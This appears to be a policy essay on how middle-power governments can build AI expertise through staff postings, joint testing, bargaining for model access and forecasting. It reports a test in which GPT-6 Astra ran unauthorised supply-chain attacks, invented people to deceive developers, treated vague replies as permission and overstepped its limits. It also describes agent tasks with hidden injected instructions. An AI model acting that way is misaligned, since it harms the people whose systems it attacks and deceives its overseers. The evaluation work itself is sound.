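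Much of the testing is also the same everywhere. Whether a model can take over a standard company network does not depend on which government tests it, so if ten governments each built that test, they would pay for roughly the same finding ten times. A second team may catch the first team's mistakes, but a tenth will rarely add much. The case for sharing is weaker for questions about a country's own languages or equipment, which foreign testers may not think to ask.

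Experts also have know-how that their reports leave out. Testers seldom describe in print the setups that failed, or how they distinguished a model that could not do a task from one they had prompted badly. They could write more of this down, but a newcomer usually learns it faster by working alongside them.

Governments seem to want this kind of help. After UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

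### Four kinds of posting

In a secondment, a person works for another body for a fixed term and expects to return to their original employer. The European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2025) gives unusually full terms for officials whom governments lend to the AI Office. UKRI's *Managing conflicts of interest of EPSRC-seconded staff* covers people on loan to a British research funder, and an AI institute could adapt its rules. The table lists what a government would have to settle for the other kinds of posting.

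| Posting | Who pays | Length | Clearance | Confidentiality | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab or university to government | Home employer, host or both, by agreement | By agreement | Needed for secret tests | UKRI forbids secondees to use its confidential information in their other job | To an employer that may have a stake in the results |
| Ministry or agency to the country's own institute | One part of the state or another | By agreement | Some officials will already have it | The state's usual rules | To the old job or a new one |
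| One country's institute to another's | No published terms found | No published terms found | The host would have to accept the visitor's clearance or carry out its own checks | The host may hold secrets belonging to companies | No published terms found |
| National government to the EU AI Office | Home employer pays salary and social security, and the Commission may add an allowance | 24 months at first in the 2025 notice | The notice requires it only for EU delegations | Commission rules on confidentiality, loyalty and conflicts of interest | The expert keeps the home employer, but the notice names no return post |

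There seems to be no public record of a frontier lab lending a researcher to a national AI institute. UK AISI describes its senior people from the labs as recruits. The technology department that houses UK AISI did borrow a member of staff for 11 months from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank. He wrote on LinkedIn that he had played a key role in drafting the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to a press story reposted by Salisbury CND, a local campaign group, as *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*. The repost is a weak source.

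Adam Beaumont's time at UK AISI is the best example of a move from an agency to an institute and back. He came from GCHQ to be interim director in late 2025, and in August 2026 he was returning to a previous position there, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). His return gives GCHQ someone who has seen how the institute chooses and runs its tests. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that he replaced Oliver Ilott, the founding director, who had left to become the technology department's interim director general for AI. Ilott brought his knowledge of testing to that job, where he was in charge of policy.

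Both men led the institute, so their moves are weak evidence of how a posting would work for an ordinary official. A finance ministry would probably gain more by sending a mid-career official, who could spend a year helping with cyber tests and then return to work on payment systems. There is no known documented case of such a posting.

There also seems to be no example of an exchange between two countries' institutes, although Britain and the United States raised the possibility in April 2024. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* said that their agreement would "enable expert talent transfers". ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* reported only that the institutes would look into the possibility of exchanges. In May 2024 UK AISI announced an office in San Francisco, partly to work more closely with its American counterpart. An office abroad gives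 a government some of the contact that an exchange would, while its staff stay on its own payroll, but few countries could afford one.

The EU scheme is better documented, though mostly in calls for applicants. In a letter to ambassadors, Charalambous (2024), a head of unit at the Commission, asked for 20 national experts for the new AI Office: six technology specialists, seven lawyers and seven policy specialists. They would stay for one year, extendable up to four. The letter does not show how many came.

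The December 2025 notice was for a post coordinating the EU's strategy for spreading AI through industry and public services. An official who took it would learn a lot about European policy but little about testing models. The European Commission had already advertised the post with a deadline of 25 November, and the December notice moved the start from the first quarter of 2026 to the second. That may mean too few suitable people applied the first time.

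The Commission pays qualifying secondees a daily allowance of €180.65, according to Cedefop's *Adjustment of subsistence allowances for SNEs*. Paid every day, that comes to about €66,000 a year. The home government keeps paying the secondee's full salary while they are away, so it has good reason to care what they learn.

### What governments have promised about staff

Britain and Australia signed a memorandum of understanding in Canberra on 25 May 2026. Their institutes agreed to share information about frontier AI, do joint research and develop good practice in testing. The agreement would also "open the door to staff exchanges", according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

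The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists the other aims but leaves out the exchanges, so its readers would not learn that Australia might send anyone. The overview describes Australia's institute as "currently being established", so Australia may have had nobody to send yet.

The British and German governments issued a joint statement on 30 June, three weeks after Germany decided to create its institute. They committed to sharing good practice in testing, aligning research priorities and building capability through "exchanges of knowledge and expertise". The text, in the German-British Chamber of Industry and Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, mentions "novel collaboration between our teams" but no secondment scheme, length of stay or budget, so the governments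 could meet the commitment with a weekly video call.

On 30 November, Andy Burnham told MPs that he was "opening up the capabilities and expertise" of UK AISI to other countries. 10 Downing Street gave no terms, numbers or dates. The offer could mean anything from answering emails to lending staff, and the larger commitments would soon strain the institute. If Britain lent two people to each of 20 governments, a fifth of the institute's 200 staff would be on loan.

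Other governments have made similar but vaguer commitments. France and Germany announced a partnership on AI security and development in July 2026, according to MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026). Britain and Japan intend to deepen cooperation between their institutes, according to the UK government's *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership*.

There is no public sign yet that any government has posted a researcher to another under these agreements. The Australian and German agreements are recent, and a government might not announce the posting of one researcher. But more than two years have passed since Britain and the United States promised to exchange experts.

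Governments have a better record of sharing tests and documents, which are easier to share than people. The UK AISI blog lists two pre-release tests with the American institute, one of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and one of OpenAI's o1 the next month. In July 2026 the two institutes published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Kendall had promised in April that Britain would publish good practice on testing at the institutes' July meeting, and on 23 July UK AISI posted an account of the discussions at that meeting, held in Seoul.

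### A joint test of AI agents

The group that met in Seoul is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which connects national AI institutes and the EU's AI Office. It has published three joint tests, and its members used the third, in July 2025, to work out how to test AI agents. Nine members took part, and the United States did not. Britain led the work on cybersecurity, and Singapore led on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the work in detail.

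The testers gave each agent 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and file search. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third group, nobody intended harm, but a careless agent could cause it. For example, an agent asked to post the tweets in a file might publish one that contained a password.

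Singapore ran two models on these tasks, a larger closed model and a smaller open-weight one. Two other models then judged what the agents had done, and people who knew each language also checked the record.

The larger model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average, ranging from 33 to 57 per cent depending on the language. The smaller model averaged about 23 per cent. In the Network's previous exercise, which mostly tested conversation, the best scores were near 99 per cent. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the gap is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

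The pass rates are easy to misread. An agent could fail an innocent task by refusing it, using a tool wrongly or doing harm. In English, about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks ended in an execution failure. A minister who heard that the better model "failed 54 per cent of safety tests" might picture fraud in more than half the cases, when some of those failures were due to incompetence.

Differences between languages also need careful interpretation. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but not for both models. Singapore ran each combination of model and language only once, and mistakes in translating the tools made some tasks fail. If the 156 tasks were a random sample, a pass rate of 46 per cent would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

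The better judging model disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. The models were usually too lenient. In one case, an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts, and the models rated the request as harmless. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A government that relied on automatic scoring in those languages would get some of the least reliable results, which is a good reason to include people who speak those languages.

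The exercise also produced the kind of know-how that supporters of exchanges have in mind. The testers' first instructions to the judging models listed only kinds of failure, and the models sometimes flagged a failure when the agent had done well. If a translator changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could break. Seah and colleagues wrote these lessons down, so a tester in Warsaw can avoid the same mistakes without travelling. The participants probably learned much more that did not fit in the report.

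### Who ran the models

An institute could take part in the three exercises without learning to run a test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each of the ten member institutes did. In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the exercises.

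Kenya's part grew over time. In the second exercise its staff annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring method. Adan and colleagues call this a "control gap", because Kenya could contribute ideas but could neither decide what to test nor repeat the test later. They accept that they cannot tell from the records whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles. Canada is a rich country, so lack of money alone does not explain the pattern.

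They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise. This would slow the exercise down, because an inexperienced team would make mistakes that Singapore's would not. But that team could then run the next test, which matters more if the purpose is to spread expertise.

Australia ran its own tests in both of the later exercises before it had a finished institute, drawing on what the Australian Government's *AI safety science* describes as "expertise from Australian researchers". A government can therefore take part in joint tests before it has an institute, and doing so can help it decide whom to hire.

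Smaller projects may teach more, because with only two teams, neither can easily leave the main work to the other. After the third exercise had shown that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them, the institutes of Singapore and South Korea followed up with a joint project. They tested agents on 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival, partly to share what each side had learned about testing. Their paper, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), credits all the contributors equally.

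### Shared tools

A government can also learn some of what a posting would teach by downloading published tools and guidance. UK AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, published in June 2026, shares the methods and practices UK AISI developed while using the software. UK AISI has since published Transect, which helps testers follow what an agent did, and a tool that saves computing time by stopping a test once the result is precise enough.

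Two engineers in a ministry could use Inspect to test an open-weight model on documents in their own language within a few weeks. Countries that use the same software can also compare results more easily. But the Network has not settled on one tool, and Singapore ran the 2025 exercise on its own platform, Moonshot.

The playbook slightly weakens the case for postings, because beginners have less need to watch others make mistakes they can read about. But officials cannot learn from instructions for running a test whether its result should change their ministry's plans. They are more likely to learn to judge that by watching experienced testers argue about an ambiguous result, and by having to explain one themselves.

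### Where people go when they come back

A posting helps the government at home only if the person returns to a job that uses the training. An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a ministry gets *n* trained people back each year, a share *u* of them go into jobs where they use what they learned, and a share *q* of its trained staff leave each year. The number of trained staff stops growing when as many leave as arrive:

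*S* = *n* × *u* / *q*.

If two people return each year, all to relevant jobs, and 30 per cent of trained staff leave each year, the ministry settles at about 6.7 trained staff (2 / 0.3). If half of those who return go to unrelated jobs, it settles at about 3.3. It would then have to send twice as many people to get back to 6.7. Giving everyone who returns a relevant job would have the same effect and cost much less.

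Training officials through postings also takes time. In the better case, the ministry has 2 trained people after the first return, 3.4 after the second and about 5.5 after the fifth. If each posting lasts two years, four of the ministry's officials are always away.

The formula wrongly treats all trained people as equal. Someone who came back three years ago may remember models that nobody uses any more, so a ministry may need to send people back for a few weeks at a time. But when an official leaves the finance ministry for the banking regulator, the country keeps the expertise that the ministry loses.

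A ministry is more likely to benefit from a secondment if it agrees on the official's return job before she leaves. For example, an official might spend a year at UK AISI, having agreed to return to a job judging what new test results mean for the country's payment systems. The agreement gives her a reason to learn what that job requires and her manager a reason to ask what she is learning.

### Conflicts of interest, lost staff and the host's own aims

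Borrowing staff from an AI lab creates the most obvious conflict of interest. A researcher on loan from OpenAI could learn how an institute tests OpenAI's models and those of its competitors, then go back to OpenAI. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) requires a yearly declaration of interests and forbids secondees to pass on its confidential information. Rules like these would help, but no one can check what a secondee remembers. It would be safer to have people from labs teach or build tools, and to keep them off tests of any named company's model.

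The European Commission avoids most of the problem by normally accepting only people who work for public administrations, with rare exceptions for bodies such as universities. That rule excludes the people who know most about how labs train their models. Britain has preferred to recruit outsiders and limit their investments. According to the UK government, it did this with Ian Hogarth from the day of his appointment in June 2023. This approach works better for people who have left a company than for those it still employs.

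A think tank that wants to shape policy could, like a company, gain a good deal from lending staff to government, even if it sells no AI. In another case from the story that Salisbury CND reposted, the Tony Blair Institute hired the civil servant who was to lead the government's AI programme, then lent the same person back to do that job.

The host may also keep the people it borrows. A country with five specialists that sends one to London gives up a fifth of its capacity, and that specialist may decide to stay for better pay and more interesting models to test. The European Commission expects to hire about 40 contract agents for the AI Office during 2027, if its budget allows, according to its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). A national expert already working there on secondment would be a strong candidate.

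A government that sends an official to an AI lab can make staying there less attractive by continuing her salary and pension and promising her a better job when she returns. It could also ask her to repay some of the cost if she leaves government within a year or two, but a lab that wanted her would pay this for her. A very small country may do better to invite a foreign expert for three months to train several people at once.

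A partner government also has its own aims. Britain wants to stay on good terms with the labs and with Washington, and a visitor to UK AISI will see only what Britain and the companies allow. Kendall said that working with other middle powers should not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States. Germany's digital minister, Wildberger, likewise added to the joint statement that the cooperation reflected Germany's membership of the EU and the AI Office's powers, and that it did not rule out work with other partners.

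Loyalty rules can limit what a government learns from an expert it sends abroad. A national expert at the AI Office must be loyal to the Commission while she is there, so her government should not expect her to report on the Commission's private discussions. It can still expect her to return with a better understanding of AI. To depend less on any one host, it can send the next expert somewhere else, such as Singapore.

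### A reserve of cleared experts

O'Brien and colleagues propose a different way for the US government to borrow people. The government would maintain a National AI Reserve Corps, a pool of technical experts from companies, universities and elsewhere with existing security clearance, whom agencies could call up in a crisis. Agencies could also sign "zero-hour" contracts with outside experts in advance, so that the experts could start work as soon as they were needed. Hiring now typically takes months, but even a few days' delay would matter in a crisis such as an AI-enabled attack on a power grid.

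A reserve would answer some of the objections to ordinary postings. Members keep their jobs, so no employer loses a specialist for two years. Before an emergency, the government can carry out security checks, ask about shareholdings and decide which companies' models each member may examine. O'Brien and colleagues also want either to reform the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities and some other organisations lend staff to federal agencies, or to create a new power to bring in people from private companies.

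Some conflicts of interest would remain. If a lab's model caused the crisis, the people who understood it best would work for that lab, so the government would have to treat them as witnesses rather than advisers. A reserve of experts would also be a poor way to teach officials, because its members work elsewhere except during a crisis. A ministry would still need someone on staff who knew what to ask them.

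A middle power would have a smaller pool of experts, and in a worldwide emergency several governments might call on the same people at once. Neighbouring countries could share a list of experts and agree in advance to accept each other's security checks, though this would be difficult for countries that do not already share secrets. They could begin with an inventory of the people in government who already have AI security skills, which O'Brien and colleagues also recommend. The inventory would cost little and would show each ministry whom it could send on a posting and which jobs to hold open for them.

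## The case that understanding is not the main shortage

Better understanding can clarify a government's choices without making them easier. Even if a government trained its officials, opened an institute and sent people abroad to learn, an American company could still decline to sell it a model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the EU's at 5 per cent. It concludes that states unable to build frontier models will have to choose between dependency and weakness.

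Some writers therefore want governments to put money and political effort into gaining bargaining power or using existing AI. Others object to the focus on transformative AI, because AI already harms people and many countries still lack internet access and trained staff.

### Something to trade

Anton Leicht blames much of governments' inaction on the awareness gap, but he also thinks an aware government needs something to offer. He advises middle powers to find a "bottleneck", a sector that stands between AI progress and its real-world effects, and to build their economic and foreign policy around it. The obvious example is the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography systems that print the most advanced chips (Chatham House, *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, 2026). Leicht also mentions robotics in South Korea and Japan, and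 industrial production in Germany.

His reasoning about industry comes down to a multiplication. Suppose AI makes factories *m* times as productive, the United States has industrial capacity *C*, and an ally adds capacity *A*. Together they produce

*m* × (*C* + *A*).

In an invented example where *m* is 3 and *C* is 100, an ally with a capacity of 20 adds 60 units of output. To add 60 units alone, the United States would need AI that raised *m* from 3 to 3.6. In a close race with China, the United States might find it easier to share its models with the ally. The argument fails if AI soon lets Americans build the extra factories themselves, which Leicht says many people in the field expect. He thinks the history of trade makes this less than certain.

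Countries without a bottleneck may still have land and electricity. In a June 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht proposed "compute-for-access". The host country would get a large data centre built quickly, ideally a gigawatt within one to two years. In return, the lab using it would guarantee in writing to sell that country the same models it sells to American customers. The deal could appeal to labs because they are short of computing power to run their models, and some may want to depend less on American politics.

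Leicht would rather governments sign such deals with labs than with Washington. He cites the Technology Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States, which ran into trouble in December 2025 when American negotiators brought in food safety standards. A lab that has promised access in exchange for a data centre has reason to lobby against American restrictions. But labs can be unreliable too. By Leicht's account, OpenAI backed out of its part of the British plans, citing copyright and energy prices.

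When Leicht gave the interview, no existing deal contained the guarantee of equal access he wanted. Such a guarantee would also not ensure access in every case. That month, a US directive ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the US government lifted the controls, according to Brookings. Speaking during the suspension, Leicht said it would not have broken a promise of equal access, because Americans had lost the models too. For restricted programmes such as Project Glasswing, he thinks a country would also have to meet shared security standards, including limits on its firms' ties to China.

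Advocates of bargaining disagree about how hard to push. A proposal from the research organisation Forethought would have middle powers insist on equal commercial terms. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, another posting of the same proposal, says they should be willing to turn to China if the United States refuses. Brookings warns that using supply-chain positions to apply pressure would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. Who is right depends on how Washington would react. Testing a model can't settle that, and a good trade negotiator may know more about it than an AI researcher.

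### What the negotiator has to know

Leicht's own examples show why negotiators still need some understanding of AI. He worries that American investors, such as Jeff Bezos's company Prometheus, will buy up manufacturing firms before the owners realise what AI could make them worth. An owner who thinks a factory is worth a few hundred million might gladly accept a few billion and still have sold too cheaply. Leicht wants governments to screen these purchases, but to do that, officials have to forecast what AI will be able to do and which factories will matter as a result.

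Chatham House reaches a similar conclusion about two of its four strategies for middle powers. A country that specialises in one part of the supply chain needs to know how frontier capabilities are likely to develop. A country that aligns with a superpower should keep enough technical staff to "integrate, monitor and evaluate foreign AI systems", in case the terms of that alignment get worse.

Leicht could reply that countries have gained their strongest positions without any AI evaluators. Taiwan's comes from TSMC, a chipmaker founded in 1987. The United Arab Emirates had money and energy to offer, and Chatham House credits it with careful bargaining. A government promised equal access also doesn't need to judge which model is best, because it gets whatever Americans can buy.

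Leicht's *Import Imperatives* separates three risks for countries that import AI. The supplier may raise prices or provide a weaker version, cut back supply when computing power is scarce, or stop service altogether. A country can protect itself against high prices by making it easy to switch supplier. Against shortages, it can buy from several providers or build some computing capacity of its own. For a complete cut-off, Leicht suggests secure domestic data centres for the most sensitive work and a fallback developer in a friendly country, such as France's Mistral. These protections differ greatly in cost, so a government that misjudges the risk could waste a lot of money.

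Two competent engineers could check for a weaker version without the support of a large institute. They could run the same 400 tasks through one account at home and another in the United States, then compare the scores. If the two models were identical and passed about 60 per cent of the tasks, and the tasks were independent, chance would produce a gap of more than seven percentage points only about one time in twenty. A gap that large would give the government a reason to complain.

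### Learning by using

Leicht also makes the case for adoption in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), a paper written with the American AI policy analyst Dean Ball for the Carnegie Endowment and the Foundation for American Innovation. Leicht and Ball argue that middle powers can still compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. The foundation's summary treats guaranteed access and bottlenecks as questions that countries have yet to answer. Under their plan, countries would therefore still need to bargain, because adoption depends on access to the models.

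RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, published in February 2026 by Broderick McDonald and two colleagues, argues that for most uses, from manufacturing to healthcare, a model "near the front of the pack" is enough if people make it part of their daily work. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source AI Critical for Middle Powers’ Global Standing* recommends open-source models for the same purpose and calls national frontier models a distraction for most governments. When Britain's AI institute changed its name, Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wrote in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* that the government should have made it an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using AI.

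Using AI teaches things that testing does not. An evaluator may find that a model reads X-rays well, but only a hospital using it will discover that its nurses ignore the alerts or that two wards record the same condition differently. The RUSI paper recommends that Britain and Canada try out military AI under realistic conditions and use what they learn in later tests and purchases. *Canada Doesn't Need to Win the AI Race* (Dippel, 2026) makes a related criticism of Canada's national strategy of June 2026, AI for All. It supports the strategy's aims but says that success depends on a transition inside firms that the strategy never mentions and too few leaders can see.

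Officials still learn little from everyday use about AI abilities they never try, such as breaking into a network. CIGI's *Canada's AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy* makes the broader complaint that the United States and China build their AI policies around strategic advantage more than productivity. CIGI argues that Canada needs to understand their competition because it will affect the conditions under which Canada pursues its own plans.

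The main dispute is over whether a slightly older model is good enough. Leicht thinks small differences in capability could become decisive in competitive markets and in defence, where attackers may have models close to the frontier. He compares this to financial traders spending heavily to gain microseconds. But he told 80,000 Hours that a lead of a few months may matter little if a new product takes 24 months to manufacture. Both sides may therefore be right about different uses. A hospital can probably plan its shifts with last year's model, while a bank's security team may need this month's. Someone in government has to tell these cases apart before signing a contract that covers both.

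Buying an ordinary system takes less specialised knowledge. Suppose a company tells a benefits agency that its software decides 95 per cent of claims correctly. On a million claims, that would mean 50,000 wrong decisions. The agency should ask who would suffer from them, how the company measured the 95 per cent and how often the agency's own staff make mistakes. Most governments already employ auditors and statisticians, who can ask these questions without having worked on a frontier model. Supporters of adoption are right that officials can learn much of this on the job.

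The RUSI paper, however, does not treat learning on the job as enough. Its plan for Britain and Canada also includes joint testing with UK AISI, better pay for specialists and an exchange programme. The paper puts deployment first but recommends paying for expertise at the same time.

### Harms that have already happened

When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in 2025, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact objected that safety work has to cover bias and transparency. It warned that if ministers stop asking what data companies use to train AI, they will leave decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards*, 2025).

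The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, criticised the change for a different reason. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf (2025) feared that UK AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory would lead to superficial checks that cleared frontier models for military use before they were ready, despite their security weaknesses and the risk that an adversary could extract sensitive data from them. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry. This is a demand for better testing, and also a serious objection to UK AISI's way of working, which depends on the labs' cooperation.

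The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Will Canada govern AI for the public good* argues that the race between the United States and China has pushed governance to the margins, and that Canada went to an international summit without a functioning AI law or meaningful protection for workers. It attributes this to the rush to develop AI. A government could slow that rush and still want people who can judge what the next model will do.

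Poorer countries have a stronger case for putting other needs first. Okolo and Raji report that only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries have internet access, compared with 67 per cent worldwide. In low- and middle-income countries, an estimated 70 per cent of children cannot read and understand a simple text by the age of ten. Almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States. Advice to trade data-centre capacity for access to models is of little use to a country with neither the capacity nor a company willing to build it.

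These countries also have less say in international rules. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. By July 2025, neither they nor any other country in the Global Majority had signed it. Okolo and Raji use that term for marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania. Some may not have wanted to sign. Okolo and Raji argue that such countries should help originate agreements, because they often join after others have written the text.

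The African Union's 2024 AI strategy has different priorities. The risks it lists include pollution from AI infrastructure, unemployment, biased systems and the loss of indigenous knowledge. At a summit in Rwanda the next year, 49 of the Union's 55 members endorsed a declaration on AI, alongside a proposed $60 billion fund for infrastructure and new companies. A ministry with three AI specialists would have trouble keeping up with these plans even if it did no work on superintelligence.

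Okolo and Raji's figures show how much is missing, but not that interest in transformative AI caused the shortage. Low school attainment and poor internet access are much older problems. Still, few people could work on both subjects, so the two do compete for their time. A Kenyan researcher who spends a month writing fraud tests for the network of AI institutes cannot spend that month checking a system her own government is about to buy.

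A country needs such a person to set some priorities but not others. A minister can decide that rural clinics need internet access without knowing anything about Claude Mythos Preview. But if she plans to create 50,000 call-centre jobs over ten years, she needs advice on how soon AI might do that work, and a company selling AI to call centres would be a poor source. The same adviser could also check whether a medical chatbot works in Kiswahili, because the two tasks share many skills, such as designing a fair test, finding speakers of the language and noticing when the scoring has gone wrong.

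### A forecast for 2050 and another for 2028

How much a country should give up to prepare for transformative AI depends on when it expects that AI to arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with good forecasting records, published a forecast of late arrival in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming AGI arrived by then, the median year was 2050. Multiplying 80 per cent by a half gives roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, although combining two medians this way is only approximate.

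Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecast much faster progress the month before, according to The Decoder. He put the chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028.

The two forecasts concern different events, so Clark and the panel could both be right. An AI system might build its successor and still be a worse lawyer than the top tenth of lawyers. Clark sees results that the panel does not, but his company benefits when people expect rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. That is a reason to move the panel's forecast to an earlier date, though no one knows how much earlier.

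If the slow forecast is right, a poor country could reasonably spend the next five years on schools, internet access and ordinary software, because much of what its officials learned about today's frontier models would be out of date before they needed it. If the fast one is right, even rich countries are short of time. A data centre that takes 18 to 24 months to build, started at the beginning of 2027, would open between mid-2028 and the start of 2029. By then, according to Clark's odds, AI would more likely than not be building its own successors.

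More expertise may not settle when AGI will arrive, because experts themselves disagree, with some expecting it in 2050 and others sooner. A government that waits for its new institute to decide between the forecasts could wait for years and still have to guess. Specialists can reduce the uncertainty, for example by telling ministers which test results would make the earlier forecast more likely, but they cannot remove it.

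### What waiting would cost

Building expertise costs much less than the other plans. Britain's £66 million a year for its institute is about 6 per cent of the £1.1 billion that Canada, according to RUSI, has announced for domestic computing. The most ambitious alternative is a frontier model that allied governments would build together. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that this would take about $500 billion over four years and about 3 million advanced chips, and that each six months of delay would add at least $100 billion. He does not recommend the project while trading for access might still work.

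These are Leicht's rough guesses, but they show why he objects to preparing for too long. If a government spent a year building an institute before approaching any lab, the delay could cost it far more than the institute did. He expects the terms on offer to get worse as AI becomes more important, and tells governments to plan in months. On this point, the advocates of bargaining have a stronger case than those who would finish building expertise before doing anything else.

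Few governments face such a strict choice. A negotiator, a lawyer and two engineers who follow published tests could begin talks with a lab now, and the government could hire more testers while the data centre was being built. The contract could let the government review the terms after a year, when its staff would know more about what it had bought.

A country with only three specialists might do best to assign all three to the systems it is about to buy and rely on other governments' published tests of frontier systems. Its legislators could still learn the basics in a half-day session like AI Safety Asia's. The country might hear late about a dangerous new capability, but it would have someone who can tell it whether the software in its hospitals works.

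## Does sound assessment need models that companies and Washington can withhold?

A government that has hired specialists still has to decide how hard to push for pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before its developer releases it. Supporters of national institutes think this early access makes an institute's advice worth having. For example, UK AISI could publish results on Claude Mythos Preview within a week of the announcement only because Anthropic had let it run the model.

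Others think that released models, open-weight models and other bodies' reports are enough for most policy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri partly agree. They want UK AISI to rely less on early access, and note that doing less early-access testing would free up its staff.

Early access usually gives testers more than extra time. The company may also switch off the model's safeguards for them and answer their questions. A government that buys the same model on release day gets neither, and this matters most when it is testing for dangerous abilities that the safeguards hide.

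UK AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), shows what testers can learn this way. UK AISI put the model in a simulation with its cyber filters off and watched for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that others will install. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack of this kind in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. It also invented people to deceive developers. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

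The testers then rewrote the instructions to limit the model to certain local systems, and it still occasionally attacked others. They could not say how often this would happen in real use, because the model may have noticed that it was in a simulation.

UK AISI ran this test before OpenAI released the model in early September but did not publish the results until 28 September. OpenAI could act on them before then, while a ministry in Lisbon that relied on the published results read them about three weeks after customers began using the model.

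### The dispute of September and October 2026

The US government had been taking more control of access for months. In May its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June President Trump ordered a voluntary process in which companies would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI's executives said no such process existed yet, although the White House was already asking the company to stagger a release. Sam Altman told his staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*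 (2026). By August the White House was deciding which organisations could use the two companies' restricted models, according to CNBC's sources, though it still called participation voluntary (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved organisations. The Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received it, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release tests (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed this in a letter to the MP Liam Byrne, writing that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). He added that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and the Cabinet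 Office said the same on 9 September (LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*).

Politico, citing a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them (CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). The official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model" and that the White House wanted to secure American systems first (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*).

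The next day a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, while OpenAI declined to comment, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic would not discuss the report with Politico. However, it had written when announcing Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad (Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*).

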